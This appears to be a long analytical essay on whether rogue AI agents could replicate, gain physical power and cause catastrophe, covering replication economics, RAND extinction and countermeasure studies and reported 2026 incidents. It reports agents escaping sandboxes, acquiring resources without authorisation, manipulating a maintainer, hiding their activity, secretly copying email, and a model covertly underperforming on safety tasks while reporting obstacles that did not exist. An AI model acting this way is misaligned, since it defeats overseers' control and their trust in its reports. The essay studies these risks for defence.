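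Models have done badly at earning money so far. In its assessment of early 2026, METR gave an agent $5,000 and four days online, and the agent earned nothing in any of four runs. Four runs is a small sample, since an agent that made money in one run out of three would still fail all four about one time in five. Four days is also a short time for a person or a machine to find customers. But the result contrasts sharply with the good scores on RepliBench's simplified money tasks, so being able to operate an account is evidently different from having something that strangers want to buy.

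In 2025, Anthropic ran a longer test, letting Claude manage an automated shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost. This happened even though Claude had advantages that an escaped agent would lack, such as legal premises, a friendly landlord and people to restock the shelves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they might not fail in the same way now.

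Claude Mythos 5 also failed to raise the money for a phone number during its hacking test, but it then found a way to do without one. An agent that can find such workarounds doesn't have to earn as much.

An agent could steal all the money it needs instead of earning it. Experiments provide little evidence about how well this would work, because researchers can't responsibly let an agent rob real people. Tests of honest earning may therefore understate the income of an agent that would steal. A single large theft could also pay for a very long period of operation. The graphics processor that ran Palisade's smaller models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. At that price, METR's $5,000 would keep one copy running for 104 to 208 days with no income.

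### When copies multiply

Staying alive on savings is different from growing. Suppose that each copy earns *e* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run, and that people shut down a share *s* of the copies every day. If the agents spend all their earnings on compute, each copy pays for *e*/*c* copies the next day, and a share 1 − *s* of those survive. The number of copies therefore multiplies each day by

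(1 − *s*) × *e*/*c*.

The numbers here are only illustrative. With earnings of $500, costs of $400 and a daily shutdown rate of 10 per cent, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, so the population grows by 12.5 per cent a day. It doubles in about six days, and one copy becomes a thousand in about two months. If people shut down 25 per cent a day instead, the multiplier is 0.75 × 1.25 ≈ 0.94, so the population shrinks by about 6 per cent a day and halves in eleven days. At a shutdown rate of 20 per cent, the number of copies stays the same.

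A moderate change in how fast people respond can therefore decide whether the population grows rapidly or dies out, even if the agents are equally capable in both cases. The earning tests matter so much because if *e* is zero, the multiplier is zero, however cheap computers are. If a copy can reliably earn anything, the threshold may be low. With running costs of $24 to $48 a day and a 10 per cent shutdown rate, a small model would need to earn only about $27 to $53 a day to grow. A model that needed eight of the more powerful processors would cost roughly $480 to $770 a day at the rental prices Air and colleagues give, although one such installation can usually handle many jobs at once.

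None of these quantities would stay constant. Earnings per copy would fall as thousands of identical agents competed for the same customers or tried the same fraud on people who had already heard of it. Shutdowns would come in bursts, because a cloud provider that found a pattern identifying the agents' accounts might cancel most of them in an afternoon. If a purge removed nine copies in ten, the population in the growing example would recover in about 20 days. To end the problem for good, people would have to remove every copy or permanently change one of these quantities, for example by making it harder to rent computers anonymously.

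### What stolen compute changes

An agent that hijacks machines pays no rent. As *c* approaches zero the multiplier becomes enormous, which only means that money has stopped being the limit. What matters then is how quickly copies find new machines. If each copy takes over *h* new machines a day, and people still remove a share *s*, the population multiplies each day by

(1 − *s*) × (1 + *h*).

If 10 per cent of copies are shut down each day, each copy has to capture about one new machine every nine days to keep the population stable. At 25 per cent, it needs one every three days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If every detection led to an immediate shutdown, and the risk were the same each day, about 7 per cent of copies would be shut down daily, and one new machine a fortnight would be enough. In Air and colleagues' experiment, replication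 took between 30 and 60 minutes.

This calculation probably makes growth look too easy. The ten-day figure covers human intruders, who can sit quietly in a network, whereas a language model has to use an expensive processor heavily to run. The processor's owner will notice that it is slow or that the electricity bill has gone up, and can switch it off. Stealing computing power removes the need for customers, banks and identity checks, but it is likely to raise *s*, and it limits growth to the number of vulnerable machines.

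According to The Straits Times, Anthropic expects self-replicating agents to spread slowly for such reasons, but also to be hard to stop because there would be no central place to switch them off. These predictions are compatible, since a population of agents could be too small and slow to do much harm and still survive for years on machines that nobody looks after, as some old computer viruses have.

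Researchers still regard finding and paying for servers as a significant barrier to AI agents copying themselves outside the laboratory, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom the article quotes, thinks unauthorised replication may be more feasible in an environment already built to run powerful models.

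An agent running in an AI company's data centre would largely avoid the dilemma about size, but the company could cut the power. No single owner could do that to an agent spread across hijacked machines, but the agent would have to use a weaker model and whatever hardware it could find. No agent is yet known to have combined the capability possible in a data centre with the independence possible on hijacked machines. Even an agent that did so would control only computers, which most adults with a credit card can rent.

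## From control of computers to physical power

A computer can't move objects by itself, so an agent that controlled many computers would have to affect the physical world through some mix of sending instructions to networked machinery, messaging and paying people to do things, and commanding robots. How much of this it needed would depend on the kind of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that by AI "doom" people may mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. A system might be able to cause a disastrous blackout but be far from able to cause any of these.

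### Disrupting grids, water and finance

To black out a city or freeze a payment network, an AI system only has to get into the controls and do damage once. It doesn't have to keep its access while engineers make repairs. Human hackers have already carried out such attacks. In 2016, for example, they attacked Ukraine's grid and blacked out part of Kyiv, but engineers restored power in about an hour by switching to manual control. Banks can likewise reverse some fraudulent transfers, and stock exchanges can suspend trading.

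The harm depends heavily on how long a disruption lasts. A few hours without power is dangerous for some patients and a nuisance for most other people. After several weeks without water pumps, refrigeration or fuel deliveries, large numbers of people could die. To keep services down that long, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or break in again each time engineers restored the service. An adaptive agent would be better at breaking in repeatedly than malware such as NotPetya.

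*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, applies Perrow's idea of normal accidents to AI. Jackson and a colleague had earlier drawn on past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to describe AI failures that would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson considers all of these failures far less severe than a national or global catastrophe. He is concerned about their cumulative cost, which could cancel out much of what a country gains from AI. Estimates based on past events, however, depend on AI failures continuing to resemble those events.

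*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on another RAND project, which started from a much worse attack. In four two-hour exercises, participants played America's most senior security officials. A massive cyberattack hits the country, and a week later the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. The agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and control robots, drones, and some water and power supplies. Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Because the exercises assumed that the agents already had this control, they provide evidence about how prepared the United States is, but little evidence about whether agents could gain such control.

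### RAND's search for a route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, examines the most extreme outcome. Vermeer describes its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI system might exploit nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They asked only whether a system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

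RAND considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in decisions about launching weapons, an AI system could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control without authorisation. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

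Disease was harder to dismiss, and the RAND team couldn't rule it out as a route to extinction or say whether it was a likely one. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, an attacker could miss no more than one person in 1.6 million. RAND thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI system would then have to find and kill them by other means.

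The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and RAND calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere for people to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but says AI's role is unclear. People could in principle release these gases without AI, so the finding is mainly about the gases themselves.

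The need for secrecy would be a serious obstacle to the climate scenario. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer, and other researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Even if a system spread 300 million tonnes of gas over twenty years, it would release more than a thousand times that amount each year. It could stockpile the gas and release it all at once, but it would then have to hide the stockpile and the factories, fuel and shipping needed to build it.

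RAND considered each threat separately, but a determined attacker could combine them. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, a disease might not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come some time after the initial catastrophe.

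Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes stopping AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would help whether or not AI was the threat.

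His results are reassuring only about extinction. A nuclear war that killed seven billion people would not meet the study's standard, since more than a billion would survive. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths as a catastrophe. The original hypothesis was also easy to defend, because it holds as long as no scenario is *conclusive*. It can hold even when extinction can't be ruled out, so it doesn't establish safety.

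The first requirement, that the system aims to cause extinction, is the most questionable. Vermeer says none of his three scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for an attacker that has to work secretly in a world that people run. But people have unintentionally driven many species extinct by taking over their habitat. A system that already controlled most of the world's industry could do the same to us as a side effect of whatever it was producing.

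### Who repairs the computers

RAND's last requirement is hard to meet because, as Lee argued, computers need so much human help. Without that help, different parts of the system would fail at very different speeds.

Electricity would probably fail first. Workers deliver fuel to power stations, repair the lines, and deal with faults that automatic controls can't fix. According to the RAND report, if a pandemic killed enough of them, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Data centres have backup generators, but typically store enough fuel to run them for a few days at most.

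Processors would last longer. In 2024 Meta described training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them. It recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But the software could only work around broken parts, not repair them. If 9 per cent of a system's processors failed for good each year, about half would still be working after seven years and about 15 per cent after twenty.

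New processors would be the hardest thing to obtain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts. The factories that use these machines also depend on very pure chemicals and on specialised suppliers in many countries. A system that killed the people in this supply chain would have to rely on existing hardware that it couldn't replace.

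This gives a system that aims to keep running, or has a long task to finish, a strong reason to keep people alive. A system indifferent to its own survival would have no such reason, but it would still need to be running to kill the people in the last isolated communities, so the failure of the grid might save them.

Some people who expect a takeover think that very little equipment would be enough to solve the problem. Suppose everyone dies at once, leaving a brilliant AI system on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots it can steer. Solar panels and processors can last for decades. The robots could scavenge more of both from houses and data centres, build further robots from spare parts, and repair each other. With no competitors, the system could take as long as it needed to rebuild chip-making, using much simpler and slower methods than any company would accept.

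If the system is that capable, I think this works, because it never depended on the grid. But today's leading models need far more than one chip, and someone would have to put the robots and panels in place before the disaster. Many home solar panels also switch off when the grid fails, so the robots would have to do delicate electrical work early on. The story shows that a future system might be able to operate without people, but it doesn't show that one could do so soon.

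### Human help

While people are alive and working, an AI system doesn't need to solve the maintenance problem itself, because people already do this work and it can pay them for it. It can pay one company to host its computers, another to store equipment and a third to move it, and each job would look ordinary to the people doing it.

This solves much of the problem of physical reach, since people can do almost any physical task. It helps less with work that must stay secret. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year. A group of 30 would have about a 97 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year, but a group of 3,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance. An agent could reduce this risk by telling its helpers nothing about the plot, but people who don't know what they are working on can still become suspicious or refuse,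 as the software maintainer did in AISI's exercise.

Paid helpers are also useful only while the economy works. Money buys nothing if the shops are empty, and an electrician whose family is ill will stay at home. A system could therefore use people to prepare an attack on humanity, but it could not count on them to keep its servers running afterwards. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable avoids this problem by leaving enough survivors to do the work.

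Political power is a better model than hired labour for how an AI system could get lasting human help. When Stalin took control of the Soviet Union, he didn't have to build a state. He used his post as general secretary to put loyal people into important jobs, made and broke alliances, and waited for years. Millions of people who had no part in this kept running the railways and growing food. An AI system could try something similar, and 80,000 Hours suggests it might lobby governments, intervene in legal cases or support particular politicians. The comparison is clearly limited, because Stalin already held an office in the ruling party. A system would need an office of its own, or a person in one who was willing to follow its advice.

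### Robots

Robots could eventually replace the human helpers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots working in factories worldwide in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of these are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements, such as those needed to weld a car, so they can't walk to a substation and replace a fuse.

An agent might not need to build its own robots if it could take over other people's. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. One compromised manufacturer could then affect every robot it had sold, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers. RAND adds that existing good security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. The robots would also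 be scattered among owners who could unplug them, and most would need charging within hours.

The number of robots could grow much faster than it does now. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, describes what might happen after AI can do most mental work. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages: AI systems first direct human workers, then robots run factories that make more robots, and finally machines build things at the scale of molecules.

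The first stage needs hardly any new robots. *The Industrial Explosion* roughly estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving into manual work would double it again. Multiplying these gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten times today's physical output. This would require people to keep working and follow the AI systems' instructions.

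Once robots can build robots, their growth depends on how long they take to double in number. The number of industrial robots is now growing at 9 per cent a year, which doubles it in about eight years. It would take nearly ten doublings to match the world's workforce of about 3.7 billion people.

| Time to double | Time for robots to match the human workforce |
|---|---|
| Eight years (recent growth) | About 77 years |
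| One year | Nearly 10 years |
| One week | About 10 weeks |

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* supports a doubling time of roughly a year, after allowing for heavy regulation. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Economists can use these tables to work out how long an economy would need to build a second copy of its mines, power stations and factories if labour were free. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the natural resources that might run out first.

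A doubling time of one week would require technology that nobody has built. One year is easier to imagine, but it assumes that labour is free, which means that robots can already do everything the workers in those industries do. Forethought expects robots to lag behind software for two reasons. Computation per dollar doubles about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take between one and four years to double. Developers can also use a better model almost as soon as they have trained it, but a factory has to build each better robot.

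There would probably be a period, perhaps of several years, in which AI systems were better than people at mental work but still needed them for physical work. AI systems that attacked humanity during that period would need people to maintain their hardware. But people would also be building the robots that could end this dependence, because they would own the factories and expect to profit from them. An AI system that wanted independence might need to do little except keep those owners satisfied.

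### Taking power and leaving people alive

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that RAND studied events in the wrong order, because loss of control comes first. A system that already ruled could have part of the population make weapons, perhaps for a false reason, and use them against everyone else. Past genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled the territory. A system that nobody could remove would also have no need to hurry.

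This argument answers several of RAND's obstacles well. People in an isolated village can avoid a pandemic for a year, but they probably couldn't hide from a permanent government for a century. The maintenance problem also disappears if the system waits until robots can do the maintenance. However, the argument assumes that the system has already taken control, which would be the hardest part. It shows that extinction could follow from lasting disempowerment, but not how that disempowerment would come about.

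One way for an AI system to turn control of computers into physical power would be to make people depend on it. 80,000 Hours points out that the ability to threaten destruction is a form of power even if nobody carries out the threat. A system that controlled a country's water supply could make demands, but its threat would weaken as engineers restored manual control. The system would be in a stronger position if nobody else could do its work. It could then threaten to stop working, like a trade union whose members run everything, and the government would have to choose between giving in and letting the country come to a halt. The system would not need a robot army, but people would first have to hand over the work.

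The system would have to keep its power, which is much harder than sustaining a blackout. People can retrain, build simpler systems, or use a rival company's AI to replace the one threatening them. A system could prevent this by controlling weapons and surveillance, as dictators do, or by having enough copies in important places that removing them all would do more harm than people were willing to accept. Karnofsky's AI headquarters would also work if its defences were strong enough to deter an attack.

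| Outcome | Physical means | How long it must resist people | Need for human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Access to the controls of essential services | Hours, or weeks to cause mass deaths | None of its own; it can use the systems people maintain |
| Lasting disempowerment | Control of work, weapons or institutions that people can't take back | Indefinitely | It can rely on people, if they keep working |
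| Extinction without prior control | Means of killing almost everyone and reaching the survivors | Until the last survivors die | It must manage without people once society collapses |
| Extinction after disempowerment | Whatever its rule already gives it | It has already won | It can use people until machines replace them |

An AI system that could learn to operate without people would therefore do better to take power first and put off killing people, if it had any reason to kill them, until much later. A system like today's is very unlikely to cause a sudden extinction, because it couldn't take control of people or keep running without them. By automating the economy, people would themselves leave few physical obstacles to the slower route. But that route depends on people repeatedly deciding to build the machines and keep them connected, and they could decide differently at any point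 if they saw a reason to.

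## Whether people would notice and stop it in time

People can refuse to build those machines, or disconnect them, only if they learn that something is wrong while they can still act. Critics of the takeover argument think people will learn early, because AI systems will fail in small, visible ways long before any could cause a catastrophe, and each failure will lead people to repair software, change laws or withdraw access. Flying became safer in much this way, as investigators found the faults behind crashes and regulators made every airline correct them.

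But small failures help prevent a catastrophe only if somebody notices them, traces the cause and changes something important, and does all this faster than the systems improve. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose continuity hypothesis is a version of this argument, give the AI safety community some credit for keeping up pressure on the companies in 2026. So even by their account, correction depended partly on people who expected such correction to fail.

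Others expect correction to be slow or partial. A company may close the hole an agent used without changing the agent's tendency to look for others. People may also get used to odd behaviour. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who works on AI policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that people often dismiss such behaviour in working products as "glitches".

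An AI system might also hide what it was doing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter agent would have covered its tracks after the July attack, or resisted being switched off if a shutdown would have lowered its score. It cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between AI that misbehaves and AI that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. Nobody has reported such an escape in 2026, so the year's record mostly shows how well people catch careless agents.

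### How long people took to find out

Hugging Face noticed the July attack quickly. Agents were in its systems from 11 to 13 July, and it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI saw suspicious activity in its network on 19 July and traced the attack to its agents the next day, nine days after the attack began. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that uses AI in its defences. An organisation with weaker defences could easily have suffered more damage.

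Those nine days could matter a great deal in a larger attack. In RAND's crisis exercises, Smith and colleagues found that officials needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. If the July agents had broken into a military network instead, a government might have spent those days suspecting another country.

News of several other incidents travelled more slowly:

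| Incident | When it happened | When others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July |
| Collaboration among OpenAI's agents | From May | OpenAI made it public on 5 August |
| An agent's access to Medicare | 18 June | The news reached the government on 10 September |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
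| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise | Late July | Monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and AISI published its report on 4 August |

News of the Medicare case took 84 days to reach the government, which until then did not know to look for damage or repair the weakness. Better monitoring would shorten such a delay if the developer didn't know what its agent had done, but a legal deadline for telling victims would help more if it did.

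As critics would predict, small warnings came before the July attack. OpenAI had closed holes in its package service on 5 July, six days before agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI also said that the weakness in its sandbox was not new and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. In another case at the company, a model told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub.

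The earlier models' failure to get through was a warning, but people could easily mistake it for good news. However, the institute found that the summer's incidents shared three conditions: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Developers can change all three without a scientific breakthrough.

### The pauses and what followed

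Besides repairing the holes, the companies paused some of their work. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August it said it had imposed a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

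OpenAI also began to disclose more. On 26 August, it published its own account of the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) covers, among other subjects, difficult tasks with no safe exit. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a regular process for reporting bad behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) covered the announcement on 16 September in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI warned at the time that AI development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

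Four days after that announcement, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

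This is good evidence for the critics' claim that companies will react before a catastrophe. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its best models running and to release a new one, and it paused both over incidents that had done little known damage. It also reacted faster in September than in July. But OpenAI had spent two months on repairs and investigations before restarting its largest run, and the September agent still got out 23 days after the restart. OpenAI also decided for itself when to end each pause, and by 21 November it had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

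California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later tried to force further changes at OpenAI by suing the company on 16 November over unsafe testing, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. His lawsuit alleges at least 80 incidents, most of which had not been public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and says it has added ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response team. The court has yet to test the figure of 80. If it is roughly right, the public outcry that Kapoor and Narayanan find encouraging was a response to a small part of what had happened.

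OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations "deep access" to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for models that secretly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. Outsiders will therefore be better able to find faults than they were in July, but they may not be allowed to look everywhere they suspect one.

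In the most encouraging recent case, though a small one, OpenAI caught and published a warning sign before any harm occurred. On 18 November it disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them. The newspaper also reports that several American banks are restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop them.

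Incidents do not appear to have become rarer in the meantime. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Like the centre's earlier count, this figure may partly reflect wider use of agents, and it is too early to show the effect of the pauses.

### A scale for warnings

Governments and companies could respond more easily if they agreed on how serious an incident was. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed a scale with five warning levels above a baseline. The scale uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

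| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, tests or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in working systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
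| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The paper, published in February 2026, took no position on the current level. On 6 August the institute placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because the agents had moved from tests into working systems and the incidents all involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

Someone could use the same table to argue for a higher level. In AISI's worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. The institute itself finds three indicators in this case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation). Two indicators in one system are a criterion for Level 3, and three in one case are a criterion for Level 4. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which resembles strategic concealment. The scale doesn't make clear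 how many criteria an incident must meet to reach a given level.

Ritika Verma, one of the scale's designers, says in the *Q&A* that the difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. By that standard the summer's incidents were clearly below Level 4, since staff cancelled the agents' access and stopped the runs. Level 2 was a reasonable judgement in early August, but the disclosures since then make Level 3 easier to defend.

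A government that waited for the scale to reach Level 4 before preparing might start too late for its response to work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by then the systems concerned may already be widely used, and may act faster than people can respond.

### When the monitors miss something

Every level above the baseline also depends on somebody noticing the behaviour. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quoted a result from OpenAI, whose researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as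 safety research, and about 16 per cent on those described as capabilities research.

In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks the model may treat the tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. That would also explain why the gap grew by half when the researchers told Astra to be careful.

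This finding supports both sides. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem, measured it and published it, which is how correction should work. But they noticed because the work was poor, after the monitors meant to catch such behaviour had missed it. The task also matters because companies plan to use AI for much of the research on keeping AI under control, and a model that does this research badly, for whatever reason, slows the correction of its successors.

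OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may be harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company's safety report, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In thezvi's view, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, for now.

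OpenAI acknowledged in December that models can detect an artificial test and adjust their answers. This doesn't necessarily mean they behave worse outside it. OpenAI also described a study in which the models that reasoned most about how they were being assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. But a good test result still becomes less informative, because researchers can't easily tell whether the model would behave the same way outside the test or was adjusting its behaviour to suit the testers.

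### What a delay could cost

A late response is much more dangerous if the system can copy itself. In the illustrative case of agents that pay for their own computers, the number of copies grows by 12.5 per cent a day. At that rate, it would multiply by about 2.3 in a week and by about 34 in 30 days. It would nearly triple in the nine days that OpenAI took to trace the July attack. In the 84 days before news of the Medicare access reached the government, one copy would become almost 20,000.

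Delay can also let the copies multiply faster than people can remove them. Suppose there are 100 copies, and a response team can remove 50 a day on top of the ordinary losses. If the team starts right away, the copies are adding only 12 or 13 a day, and it can remove them all within three days. If it starts after about 12 days, there are 400 copies adding 50 a day, and it can only keep the number steady. After 30 days, there are about 3,400 copies adding more than 400 a day, and the team can't catch up without better tools or a lot of help.

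No reported incident in 2026 has grown like this. OpenAI's agents were numerous because the company itself kept starting them, so it was tolerable for people to take days or months to find out what had happened. The same delays would be much less tolerable with agents that could replicate and keep themselves running.

### RAND's last resorts

If such a system had already spread around the world, governments would have few good options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an extreme case, in which an AI system threatens human survival or the continuity of the American government and may be able to keep running without human maintenance.

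People could try to stop the AI system by exploding nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and large data centres might be especially well shielded. The attack could therefore wreck the power grid that people needed to fight back, while leaving many of the AI system's computers working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

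Another option is to shut down the internet. Governments could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that connect them to everyone else, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. Without the root servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI system could keep using the numerical addresses.

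Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough but much harder. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though some would take other routes. Any shutdown would badly disrupt finance, emergency services and industry. It would also contain the AI system without removing it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

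The third option is to fight the rogue system with other AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Its owners could give it whole data centres, an important advantage over a rogue system that had to scavenge for machines. But it might need so much independence to win that people would lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, although nobody has built them for this purpose and their abilities are speculative.

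He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to solve the problem reliably, and that even a combination of them might fail. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power, so this conclusion does not apply to an agent that is still in one data centre. He recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries before one begins, so that many governments could act quickly on the machines within their own borders.

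## What probability forecasters give to the step

Most estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI don't show how likely a misbehaving system is to gain enough power to cause one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent, and a mean of 16.2 per cent, for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Two researchers could both answer 5 per cent while holding opposite views about this step. One might think that dangerous systems will almost certainly exist but will nearly always fail to take over. The other might think that developers will probably never build such a system, but that nobody could stop it if they did.

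### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separated these possibilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he had in mind make plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

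The table compares his numbers with those of a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) who assessed the same premises in 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
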